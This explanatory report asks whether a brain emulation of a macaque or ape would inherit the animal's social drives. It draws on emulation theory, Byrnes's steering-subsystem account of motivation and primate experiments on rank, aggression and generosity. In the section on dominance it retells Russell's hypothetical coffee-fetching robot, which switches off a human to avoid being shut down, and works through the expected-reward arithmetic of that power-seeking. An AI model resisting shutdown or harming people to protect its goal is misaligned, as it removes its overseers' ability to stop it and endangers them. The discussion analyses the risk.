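# Would emulating a social primate's brain confer its social motivations?

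## What would be copied, and what counts as inheriting a motive

Brain emulation is a proposed technique for building a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet done this for a primate. Most writing on the subject is about whether a copied human would be conscious or would still be the same person. This report is about a narrower question concerning social primates, the monkeys and apes that live in lasting groups. Would the copy want what the animal wants from others, such as rank, company or the welfare of its companions, and would it still want those things if someone made it more capable? Motivation here means what a system pursues and avoids, whether or not it feels anything.

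The question matters in practice because scientists will probably try emulation on animals before people, as Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* also predicts. Brad Templeton, then chair of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reasoned in *If we are lucky, our pets may keep us as pets* (2001) that law and ethics would demand repeated success on apes before anyone scanned a human, so a working chimpanzee copy would exist some years before a human one. He thought its makers might release the software as an "open source" ape, and few rules would limit what experimenters did to it. They would enlarge the structures that are larger in humans and add information from human brain scans. On fast hardware, they might run a thousand experiments, each covering years of simulated life, in perhaps a day. Templeton expected this work to quickly produce a chimpanzee-based mind of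 human intelligence or beyond, possibly after human parents had raised it for a time.

Templeton writes only briefly about what such a mind would want. The enhanced apes might feel indebted to their creators, since "humans tend to think that way", or they might hate us, and we cannot predict which. The guess about gratitude is based on human psychology, not on anything known about chimpanzees.

Bayesian Investor's *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), a blog post that starts from Templeton's essay, considers a bonobo copy that takes between one and ten years to reach human-level ability. Its author gives at least a 20% chance that such a mind would then improve at least as fast as a human uploaded later, because bonobo minds seem about as general-purpose as ours and software minds could learn new skills quickly. Brain size might limit the bonobo if adding neurons to an existing mind is hard. In the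 post's view, the danger then depends on who owns the copies and whether they want them for military work, game characters or finding patterns in financial data. The author would like some humans to upload before the bonobos become superhuman. The post doesn't consider the bonobo's temperament, which is odd given the species' reputation for being gentler than the chimpanzee.

Templeton's timetable is out of date in one respect. In November 2015, eleven days after the bonobo post, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave up its last reserve colony of 50 research chimpanzees and ended its support for biomedical research on the species. It promised to continue work on other primates, but that work is now in doubt too, because the US government is taking steps to stop using nonhuman primates in research, according to The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026).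 Someone could still scan the brain of a chimpanzee that had died of old age. But without recordings from living animals, a scan of dead tissue leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined, so a monkey looks like a more realistic first case than an ape.

### Three ways to copy one macaque

An adult female rhesus macaque in a captive group might groom her sister, give way to one particular higher-ranking female, and know which keeper brings fruit. "Copying her brain" could mean any of three projects.

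An adult copy is an emulation of this animal as she is now, with her habits, relationships and memories. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the report that set the terms of the field, call this an individual brain emulation. Their test for an animal is that people who know it should be able to recognise it in the emulation. If the copy works, it starts out preferring the sister and being wary of the other female. But both motives are directed at particular animals, and neither animal exists in an empty simulated room.

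A raised copy starts from an immature macaque brain, or from the species' developmental plan, and learns in a simulated or robotic environment. The closest category in Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme is a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species without copying a particular animal. It would have no attachment to our macaque's sister. It could inherit only a readiness to form such attachments, and whether it formed any would depend on its companions.

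A partial copy reproduces only some brain parts or algorithms, typically those of the cortex. According to one theory, innate drives sit mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, a copy without those regions might recognise the sister's face but not feel drawn to her.

A machine can also resemble a macaque's brain without being a copy in any of these senses. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* describes a system with over 2 billion artificial neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, roughly as many as a macaque has. This similarity in size is no evidence that the system has a macaque's motives, which would have to come from how the neurons connect and respond.

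### Rank, company and concern

A social motivation is a lasting tendency to seek or avoid situations involving other individuals. The dominance drive is the motivation to gain or keep priority over others, such as at a feeding site. It is distinct from high rank. A female may make no effort to keep a high rank that nobody contests, and a low-ranking female may badly want priority but never try for it because she was bitten the last time she did. A copy that challenges no one could therefore still have the drive.

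Affiliation is motivation to be near, groom, bond with or support particular others. A monkey that huddles for warmth with whoever is closest does not show affiliation in this sense.

Empathy means being affected by another's state, and it comes in grades. At the lowest, called emotional contagion, an infant screams and our macaque becomes agitated too. At a higher grade, the infant's distress holds her attention and draws her towards it. At the highest, she acts for the infant's good, even when this leaves her worse off. An animal capable only of contagion can relieve its own distress by walking off or by silencing the infant, so evidence of contagion in a copy would be poor grounds for expecting kindness from it.

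A system can also behave as if it had one of these drives without having it. A video-game monkey programmed to groom its neighbour every ten minutes looks affiliative, but it fails to reach the neighbour if a fence is in the way. An animal with the drive goes round the fence, or gives up food to reach her sister. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model reproduces the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a language model trained on field notes about macaques would write fluently about grooming and rank in situations like those in the notes, but would be an unreliable guide to macaque motives in other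 situations.

Sandberg and Bostrom define the distinction formally. A brain has a state x that changes with inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and rule F *simulates* the brain if, from a matching start, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if F is also the same rule as f once each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain. In these terms, a motive is a feature of the rule and the current state together. Our macaque's affiliation is whatever in that rule and state turns many different inputs into outputs that bring her sister closer.

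A system can have a motive without inheriting it. An engineer could write a rank-seeking objective into a program that shares nothing with a primate brain, and the program would have a dominance drive in the functional sense. A copy inherits the macaque's drive only if the organisation taken from the macaque produces that drive.

### The conditional argument

Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that artificial intelligence will come because the brain is a machine, we will be able to emulate it, and emulating it will give us AI. A similar argument can be made about motives.

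1. What a macaque pursues and avoids depends on the causal organisation of her brain, together with the inputs her brain receives from her body and surroundings.
2. The copy preserves that organisation, in whatever detail her behaviour depends on.
3. The copy receives suitable inputs, meaning ones that affect it as the originals affected her.
4. So the copy pursues and avoids what she would, and for the same internal reasons.
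5. To have a motive, in the functional sense, is to pursue and avoid things in this way.
6. So the copy has her motives.

The argument is valid but nearly trivial. The phrase "in whatever detail her behaviour depends on" guarantees the result, because a copy that lost the dominance drive would not have preserved that detail. Chalmers acknowledges that the third premise of the original argument rests partly on a similar "definitional claim", that an emulated brain will replicate approximate patterns of human behaviour. One respondent to a survey in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about being emulated would go on expressing enthusiasm "by definition of faithful emulation".

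Definitions of this kind are still useful because they show an objector what to look for. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) sets out a parallel conditional for consciousness: if consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, then anything with the same organisation has it. A critic must either deny the dependence or specify which structure the simulation lacks. The dependence is much harder to deny for motives, understood functionally, so the remaining disputes are empirical ones about which omissions remove which motives.

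A copy could inherit a motive without exactly repeating the original's brain activity. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy's activity will drift away from the original's however good the model is. They therefore accept a model whose error stays below the brain's own noise. Motives should be fairly robust to such drift. On another day, our macaque would have taken a different path across the enclosure and still ended up beside her sister.

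Omissions are more serious, and they come in degrees. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat fidelity as a measure of how well a model's behaviour matches that of the original individual, or of a typical brain of its kind. Builders trade fidelity against resources, and may use fewer compartments per neuron or spend less computing time on tracing connections. A missed synapse could erase or distort a memory, so our macaque might no longer recognise her sister. Linssen and Koene would test the result on a comprehensive repertoire of skills. But a macaque that solves every puzzle and has no interest in company could score highly on skills alone, so tests for inherited motives would need to offer the copy choices as well as problems.

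Suitable inputs may be hard to supply. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. Supporters of the embodied-mind theory reject this separation of brain from body because they think the body is part of what constitutes a mind, and *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) concludes that their theory and uploading are incompatible. Whether or not they are right, a social animal's inputs include other animals. Our macaque's copy would need companions that respond as macaques do, which could be other emulations, very good imitations, or live monkeys it interacts with through a robot.

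### Mandelbaum's doubts, and a reply

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that an emulation would preserve much of what drives the original, partly because of chemistry. A connectome, the map of neurons and synapses that some enthusiasts hope would be enough to reproduce a mind, leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring researchers mapped decades ago, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulators. These chemicals can switch a whole circuit on or off, or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. The map also leaves out hormones such as testosterone, which predicts aggression. A copy of a person's wiring might turn out, in Mandelbaum's phrase, "a sickly sloth" where the original was full of energy. Adding the chemistry might fix this, but the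 more detail a copy needs, the less emulation seems to spare researchers from having to understand the brain.

The other part concerns feeling, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. One theory of consciousness holds that only the right biological machinery can produce feelings. If both ideas are correct, an emulation has no motives, and its intelligence is "just a spinning wheel connected to nothing". Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, and does not endorse it. He considers embodiment a small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could also give it senses, limbs and objects to interact with. This is easier to accept for an emulated human, who could interact through a keyboard, than for an emulated macaque, which would need a troop.

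The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about emulated workers, replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson says an emulation has, by definition, the same input-output behaviour as its source brain, so employers could train, instruct and reward it as they would the person, without needing to know whether its motivations were real or fake. On the chemistry, he says nearly everyone in the field had long expected that the pattern of connections would not be enough. A 2007 poll supports this last claim. Sandberg and Bostrom asked their workshop how much detail an emulation would need, and most answers fell between levels 4 and 6 of an eleven-level scale. Level 5 includes each neuron's modulation state, and level 6 adds neurotransmitter concentrations.

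In a comment under Hanson's post, a former student of Mandelbaum's objected that Mandelbaum expects a wiring-only copy to behave differently, so a definition on which the copy behaves the same doesn't answer the argument. The objection is fair, because Hanson is describing a successful emulation and Mandelbaum one that has left something out. If motives are defined by their function, the argument from feeling no longer applies. A copy that crosses the enclosure, gives up food and gets round a fence to reach her sister has a motive in this sense, whether or not she feels anything. The argument from chemistry still applies, and it has the right form because it links a specific omission to a motive that might be affected. If testosterone shapes aggression, a copy without hormones may have an altered dominance drive but keep its attachments.

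No experiment available today can test the whole argument on a primate, so the evidence is piecemeal and comes from fields that are not always in contact. For example, according to The Transmitter's *Bringing together primatologists and systems neuroscientists* (2026), those two groups study the same behaviour but rarely read each other's work.

| Kind of evidence | Link in the argument it tests | What it leaves open |
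|---|---|---|
| Theories of where motivation sits in the brain | Which parts a copy must include | Whether the theory holds for primates |
| Behavioural experiments on monkeys and apes | Which motives there are to inherit | What in the brain produces them |
| Changes to brains and genes | Which omissions weaken which motives | Whether the altered part holds the motive or only supports it |
| Studies of rearing and hormones | Which inputs the motives need | Whether simulated bodies and companions would do |
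| Worm and fly connectomes and simulations | Whether preserving organisation preserves behaviour | Whether the result extends to large brains |
| Computational models of social reward | Whether a social drive can run outside a brain | Whether primate brains work the same way |

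## Theories of where motivation sits in the brain

If an emulation copies only part of a brain, which motives it keeps depends on where in the brain they come from. The most developed theory that covers social motives comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who began publishing it as a series of online essays in 2022. Byrnes wants to know what would make a machine that works like a brain care about people. But the theory centres on a division of the brain that applies to monkeys as much as to humans, and that Byrnes traces back to the earliest vertebrates.

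### Learning and steering

In *Two subsystems* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts have to learn before they are useful to the animal. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, cerebellum and amygdala, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Early in life, its output is no more useful to the animal than random output would be. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and holds the innate drives, such as hunger and the aversion to pain.

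Byrnes stresses in a companion essay, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, that this isn't a blank-slate theory. On this view, the genome gives the cortex its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns, but doesn't supply the content. A newborn macaque's cortex would be ready to learn faces but contain no knowledge of them yet.

The steering subsystem influences the learning subsystem mainly through reward, in the machine-learning sense of a signal that makes whatever led to it more likely to happen again. The same learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game its designers reward. Likewise, Byrnes thinks the human and squirrel cortex run roughly similar algorithms, but the human brainstem might reward high social status while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. In a young macaque, being groomed might trigger such a signal.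 Her cortex and striatum would then gradually learn what tends to lead to grooming, such as whom to sit beside and when to approach.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes tries to explain how the macaque's thought of her sister can set off an innate reaction. Her concept of her sister forms after birth, in cortical neurons that the genome could not have picked out in advance, and the hypothalamus has no such concept. Byrnes proposes that the two are connected by a large set of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one particular steering signal from cortical activity. Adam Marblestone, who argued in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals, describes the process in Asterisk. An assessor starts with inputs from many neurons, keeps the ones that help its prediction, and weakens the rest. Once trained, it can set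 off the reaction by itself, so the thought of the sister triggers the reaction that at first only her touch could trigger.

Byrnes's simplest illustration is the gosling, which follows whatever suitable object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector picks out something mother-like and trains one assessor on its appearance, after which the training stops permanently. The detector can't be very selective, because goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. Byrnes offers this as a worked exercise and doesn't claim to have established the mechanism. The essay concedes that a critic could treat the whole difficulty as a reason to reject the theory.

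### Why compassion and status would need innate circuits

Byrnes holds that every motive, social motives as well as hunger, comes ultimately from the steering subsystem. On this view, an intelligent animal doesn't work out by reasoning alone that friends and high rank are worth having. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and keep asking until the answers reach something you already find appealing or unpleasant. Byrnes thinks that for ethical conduct the answers end in innate social drives. High-functioning sociopaths can plan, do science and say correctly what is honourable or fair, but honour and fairness don't motivate them. This is fair evidence that general intelligence doesn't require the usual social motives, though it doesn't show where in the brain those motives sit.

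Byrnes argues that people seek status partly because of an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He observes that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing, and that adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks thinks highly of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for their careers. The desire seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a lot from person to person, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. Byrnes thinks a learned strategy would vary less, since nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. This argument from variation is weak, because people also differ widely in learned habits such as saving money. The better evidence comes from rodents, in which small groups of hypothalamic neurons can organise social behaviour and social drives.

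Byrnes has changed his mind about how many drives there are. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) derives both compassion and the wish for admiration from one hypothetical circuit, and proposes a separate "drive to feel feared" to explain the pursuit of dominance. *Social drives 2* (2025) attributes status-seeking, credit-seeking and norm-following to a broader reward for other people's approval, but keeps separate circuits for dominance, play and loneliness. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that little of it was still worth reading. Byrnes has kept the two-subsystem division throughout and is very sure of it, but describes the specific social circuits as speculative and at best oversimplified.

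For an emulated macaque brain, the separation of dominance from approval matters more than the exact list of drives. If the two drives depend on different neurons, a faulty emulation could lose one and keep the other.

### Counting kinds of neuron

A second line of support comes from studies of cell types. Researchers can now measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells, group the cells into types, and map where each type is found in the brain. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, February 2026 preprint) reviews atlases of the whole mouse brain, which show thousands of types, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus have far more neurons but mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to contain a great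 variety of types, and one of them, Richard Masland, estimated as many as 1,000.

The preprint describes two patterns in how the number of types in a region of the mouse brain scales with the number of neurons there. Each pattern is a power law, T = cNᵏ, where T is the number of types, N is the number of neurons, and c and k are constants. A region with twice as many neurons as another should therefore have 2ᵏ times as many types. In the learning regions k is below 1, so a region with twice the neurons has fewer than twice the types, and in practice the number of types hardly rises. In the steering regions k is above 1, so a region with twice the neurons has more than twice the types.

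Chen and Macosko explain the difference by what the regions do. A general learning algorithm gains capacity from more copies of the same unit, much as an artificial neural network improves when engineers add parameters. The cortex of human ancestors doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's within about 6 million years, and Chen and Macosko attribute this to more copies of existing units. Innate behaviour gains little from copies, because each task needs its own circuit and often its own cells. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of head muscles to contract in the right order, with adjustments for breathing and for what is already in the mouth and stomach.

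In their preprint, Chen and Macosko propose that the steering regions act as an animal's "reward function", equivalent to the score used to train the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and developed all its strategy in pursuit of that score. They say an animal's reward function has a very long list of entries because an animal can fail in so many ways. They include loneliness and embarrassment on the list, and say that compassion, social bonding and curiosity are also innate drives of the steering subsystem.

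The cell counts alone don't establish this. Swallowing and breathing would need specialised cells even if compassion didn't, and the counts don't show how many cell types serve drives. The stimulation studies that Chen and Macosko cite are more relevant. Activating particular cell groups in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation, and electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus of human patients have brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity. But a site that can trigger a state may be only one part of the system that produces it. The atlases also describe mice, so applying them to monkeys depends on how similar mammalian brains are.

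The preprint's cell counts don't depend on Byrnes's work, but its interpretation of them does, so it is not a second, independent theory. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for "the inspiration for the subsystem concept" and for help with the writing. They also thank Marblestone, who in Asterisk cites a 2023 mouse atlas from Chen's group as support for Byrnes's theory but calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

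If the interpretation is right, an emulation could lose a whole drive by getting one small population of neurons wrong, with almost no effect on its average accuracy. Most steering cell types are rare, and Chen and Macosko discuss populations of only a few thousand neurons.

### Hawkins and the critics

In *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain in two, into an "old brain" and a "new brain". He holds that the new brain, the neocortex, learns a model of the world that has no goals or values by itself. He argues that a machine built on the neocortex alone would therefore be intelligent without an animal's drives, and so would not turn on us. Chen and Macosko reject the labels "old" and "new" because both parts are ancient and even fruit flies have a learning centre.

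Byrnes accepts much of Hawkins's picture but is not reassured by it, because nobody intends to build only a cortex. A useful machine needs something to determine what it pursues, and its safety depends on what the builders choose. Byrnes also thinks Hawkins is inconsistent in hoping that people will side with the new brain's higher aims against the old brain's urges, since by Hawkins's own account the new brain has no aims. Byrnes traces the inconsistency to a common intuition that noble motives, such as wanting to understand the universe, belong to the cortex, and that only hunger and lust belong to the brainstem.

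Some critics would locate motives more widely in the brain. One reader of Byrnes's essays asked whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex is organised, as a tendency to reduce errors in its own predictions, rather than from a dedicated drive. Byrnes answered that people seek out novelty and don't spend their days in dark rooms, where nothing would surprise them, but conceded that they sometimes dislike being confused. He also granted that when a connection from the cortex to the brainstem does something important, the choice of which end to credit is somewhat arbitrary.

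The same question arises for social motives. Theriault, Young and Feldman Barrett (2021) describe a "sense of should", a felt obligation to do what others expect without aiming at a better reputation or any other reward. People with this motive conform even when it earns them nothing. Byrnes's theory also fits this behaviour, even though it traces all motives to reward. A reward can train a reaction that later occurs without it, and the approval theory predicts that people will hesitate to break a norm even when they are certain nobody will find out.

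The critics have stronger evidence from illness. Chen and Macosko report that the genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is concentrated in neurons of the cortex and striatum, which both belong to the learning subsystem. The standard drugs, however, mostly act on signals such as dopamine and serotonin, which come from the steering subsystem. Byrnes mentions a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. On the two-subsystem theory, her drives may be intact while the assessors that connect them to people and situations are missing. This reading is reasonable, but it implies that damage to either subsystem can remove a social motive. An emulation would therefore have to reproduce both subsystems and the connections between them correctly.

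Motivation also depends on the body. According to Chen and Macosko, puberty, body fat and dominance can all change the relative strength of innate drives. Even an accurate emulation of the hypothalamus might produce the balance of drives from a different stage of life if it received the wrong hormonal signals.

Other critics think the cortex contains more at birth than Byrnes allows. The behavior of newborns bears on this but is hard to interpret. Two well-known books on child development report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Byrnes replies that newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so the behavior may be a general response to anything interesting. By three months, an infant has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, so its abilities may not be innate. The brainstem may also be responsible for useful things that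 newborns do without having learned them. Byrnes cites developmental researchers who conclude that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. He expects minor exceptions to his hypothesis and doesn't claim that all of it is mainstream.

### Predictions for the three copies

These writers' theories have implications for a copied macaque, though none of them discusses one. In the table, the adult and raised copies are assumed to include the whole brain, and the partial copy only the learning parts.

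| Theory | Adult copy | Raised copy | Partial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subsystems (Byrnes; Chen and Macosko) | Keeps the drives and the attachment to her sister | Has the drives, and forms attachments if its company is suitable | Can learn about monkeys, but has no lasting social drive unless its builders supply the reward |
| Cortex without goals (Hawkins) | As above | As above | Intelligent, with no goals of its own |
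| Motives spread through cortex and body | Keeps them fully only if the body's signals are right | Needs a realistic body as well as company | Keeps some motives in a weakened or altered form |
| Innate content in the cortex | Keeps the drives and attachments | Starts with some social tendencies already in the cortex | Keeps those tendencies even without the steering parts |

A partial copy of an adult monkey's brain is the hardest case, because the striatum and amygdala would contain a lifetime of learned associations, including good ones with her sister. If the builders connected these parts to a new reward, such as one for solving puzzles, the copy might still favour her sister for a while. On Byrnes's theory, the preference should fade because the signals that used to refresh it are gone. A partial copy could therefore look much more like a monkey in a demonstration during its first hour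 than it would a year later.

Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that effectively counts the fights an animal has won and makes it more aggressive as the count rises. If macaques have a similar circuit, a copy of an adult's brain would inherit the count, while a copy raised from infancy would start at zero. A copy without a hypothalamus would lack this part of the animal's history, though its cortex might still remember the fights.

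The theories disagree most clearly about whether a partial copy raised from the beginning with puzzle-solving as its only reward would seek out company that never helped with a puzzle. Byrnes and Hawkins should both predict that it would not, but under the last two theories in the table, it might.

### Dominance as an instinct and as a means

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly separated intelligence from the drive to dominate in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that intelligence no more creates that drive "than horns do". It serves goals that come from elsewhere, and in animals natural selection has built those goals into the nervous system. People expect clever machines to seize power, they argued, because intelligence helped individuals among our ancestors to dominate others, and the two came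 to seem inseparable. Yet orangutans and female elephants are intelligent without much interest in rank, and LeCun and Zador suggested that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so in their view an AI would have no wish to take over.

LeCun and Zador's reassurance does not cover an emulated macaque. A macaque's nervous system evolved by natural selection in a competitive social group, so their argument implies that a copy would have the drive too. The more one accepts their explanation of why ordinary AI lacks the drive, the more one should expect to find it in a copied social primate. Their remark about testosterone, like Mandelbaum's point about hormones, implies that the drive's strength would depend on the copy's chemistry. A partial copy without the steering parts should be closer to the machines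 they had in mind.

Lacking the drive doesn't guarantee mild behaviour, however. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves a Facebook exchange about the article, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. So for any p above zero the best policy is to press, although the robot gets no reward for power or survival themselves. Russell associated Steve Omohundro with the general point that staying in operation and gaining power are useful means to almost any goal.

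Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. The same calculation can include this risk. If people retaliate and stop the robot with probability q after it presses the button, pressing is worth 1 − q, and the robot should press only when q is smaller than p. Power-seeking therefore needs no special drive, as Russell's example shows, but Zador's reply shows that it isn't always the best choice. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* argued that both sides had missed the real question, which is how likely seeking power is to be the best course.

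LeCun gave a different answer in the same debate. He said that goals adopted as a means to an end drive behaviour much less strongly than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he argued, animals that don't live in groups, such as orangutans, would try to dominate each other too. But an animal that spends most of its time alone has little to gain from outranking others. Orangutans' lack of interest in dominance may only mean that power is of little use to them, in which case the example doesn't show how hard an intelligent animal would pursue power that was useful.

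A copied macaque could push others away from food for two reasons. She might want priority itself, or she might want the food and have learned that pushing works. One way to tell these apart is to remove the benefit of priority, for example by giving every animal as much food as it wants in a place of its own. The animals would have to be watched for a long time, because old habits would persist at first in either case. If the pushing was only a means, it should fade once it no longer helps her get food, whereas a dominance drive should keep it going. Deleting such a drive might not make the copy gentler, because she would still have a reason to push whenever food was scarce.

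## What monkeys and apes want from one another

A copied macaque can inherit only the motives the original had. Evidence about those motives comes mainly from behaviour, which researchers have studied for more than sixty years by watching monkeys and apes in the field and testing them with chains, tokens and trays of food. The findings differ a great deal between species, and some of the best-known results have not held up well.

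### Rank and aggression

Rhesus macaques have one of the stricter hierarchies among monkeys. Females stay in the group they were born into, and a daughter usually settles just below her mother in rank, with her family's support. Subordinates seldom hit back at a higher-ranking attacker, but *Morality and the Social Instincts* (de Waal, 2005) describes macaques that respond by turning on a vulnerable younger relative of the attacker. A macaque copied as an adult would therefore keep her detailed knowledge of who is related to whom, but she would no longer have the relatives who maintained her rank.

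Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives, and field studies have given conflicting results on which species' males are more aggressive, despite the chimpanzee's reputation as warlike and the bonobo's as peaceful. In 2024, Mouginot and colleagues compared 12 wild male bonobos in three groups at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with 15 wild male chimpanzees in two groups at Gombe, in Tanzania. The bonobos were aggressive about three times as often, even when the researchers counted only physical contact. Another field comparison found more contact aggression among 10 male chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda, than among 11 male bonobos at Wamba. With so few males and groups, either result could reflect local conditions as much as differences between the species.

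Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, tried to avoid this problem by studying zoo animals, whose food supply and living conditions vary less. They observed 9 groups of chimpanzees and 13 of bonobos, and recorded 3,243 aggressive acts between animals over seven years old. The two species did not differ in their overall rates of aggression or physical attacks, but they did differ in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were much more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Bonobo females also targeted males more often than chimpanzee females did. Groups of the same species varied a lot. These figures suggest that, for someone choosing a less aggressive ape to emulate, the animal's sex would matter more than its species.

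Counts of attacks are an imperfect measure of the dominance drive, though, because they don't separate fights over rank from fights over food. Zoo groups also never meet hostile neighbours, and the two species differ most in such encounters in the wild.

Field observations only partly support LeCun and Zador's example of the orangutan as an intelligent ape without much interest in rank. Adult orangutans spend most of their time alone or with dependent young, so they have no stable hierarchy like that of macaques. But fully developed males, which have large cheek pads, rarely tolerate each other. They chase and sometimes badly injure rivals when a fertile female is near. Some younger males stay for years in a smaller adult form without cheek pads, which seems to spare them many of these fights.

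So orangutans do seek priority when it benefits them. They may have a drive for it that only certain situations trigger, or they may seek it as a means to mating, and it is hard to tell which by observing them.

### Rhesus monkeys that went hungry

The most striking evidence that monkeys care what happens to each other comes from a 1964 experiment by Jules Masserman and colleagues. They trained 15 rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling either of two chains, then wired one chain so that pulling it also shocked another monkey in full view. Ten of the 15 came to prefer the harmless chain, although it brought them only half as much food. Of the other five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. In de Waal's words, these two monkeys were "literally starving themselves" to avoid hurting a companion. The monkeys in the experiment held back more for a familiar companion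 than for an unfamiliar one.

The monkeys' restraint may be kindness, but it may also be a way to relieve their own distress. A monkey receiving a shock screams and thrashes about, and a monkey that only catches the other's distress has good reason to stop causing it. In a 1959 experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever for food also stopped pressing when this shocked a neighbour, though they soon got used to the neighbour's reaction and started again. The monkeys held back for much longer and gave up much more, which is stronger evidence of a social motive, but not necessarily of a different one. The effect of familiarity fits both explanations, since a friend's screams may simply be more upsetting to hear.

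Macaques' behavior after fights suggests that their concern has limits. When a chimpanzee loses a fight, a bystander will often put an arm round the loser, a kind of contact called consolation. De Waal and Aureli found that chimpanzees consoled victims more than aggressors, and victims of serious attacks more than victims of mild ones. Using the same method, they found no consolation in macaques. De Waal suggests that comforting another animal requires a clear distinction between oneself and the other, which monkeys may lack. That can't be the whole explanation, because Elisabetta Palagi and colleagues have since reported consolation in Tonkean macaques, which are more tolerant than rhesus macaques. A copy of a rhesus macaque's brain could well inherit a strong dislike of a companion's pain but no inclination to comfort her once the pain had stopped.

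### Two tests of chimpanzee generosity

A shock is an extreme case, and most later experiments tested whether an animal will help another when it loses nothing by doing so. Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, tested 18 chimpanzees, seven in Louisiana and eleven in Texas. Each chimpanzee could pull one of two handles or hoses. Both brought it the same piece of food, but only one also gave an identical piece to a companion in the next enclosure. As a control, each chimpanzee also made the choice when the other enclosure was empty. A chimpanzee that cared about its companion's welfare should choose the shared reward more often when the companion was there.

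None of the 18 chimpanzees chose the shared reward significantly more often with a companion than alone. The Louisiana chimpanzees chose it 58% of the time with a companion and 56% of the time alone, and in Texas the figure was 48% in both cases. The position of the food mattered far more. In Louisiana, the odds of choosing the shared option nearly doubled when it was on the right. The chimpanzees were paying some attention to the rewards, because when one option in Texas fed only the companion, they chose the one that fed themselves more than 90% of the time.

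Victoria Horner, de Waal and colleagues got the opposite result in 2011. Horner told The New York Times (2011) that the earlier apparatus had probably been too complicated, and that "the chimps didn't understand what was going on". Her team used seven female chimpanzees that already knew how to trade tokens for food. Each sat facing a partner through wire mesh, with a bucket of 30 tokens beside her, according to Scientific American's *On the Origin of Cooperative Species*. She could exchange tokens of one colour for food for both animals, or tokens of another colour for food for herself alone. The researchers also wrapped the food in paper so that seeing it would not distract the apes, according to National Geographic's *Charity of the apes chimps spontaneously help each other*. The females favoured the shared reward, whatever their rank or kinship with the partner.

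Despite the contrasting headlines, the two results were similar. Horner's chimpanzees made the generous choice about 60% of the time, and those Silk and colleagues tested in Louisiana did so 58% of the time. The interpretation depends on what each rate is compared with. The Louisiana chimpanzees made that choice at nearly the same rate when no partner was present, so their 58% is not evidence that a companion influenced them. Horner's team, by contrast, concluded that their chimpanzees departed from random choice to benefit their partners.

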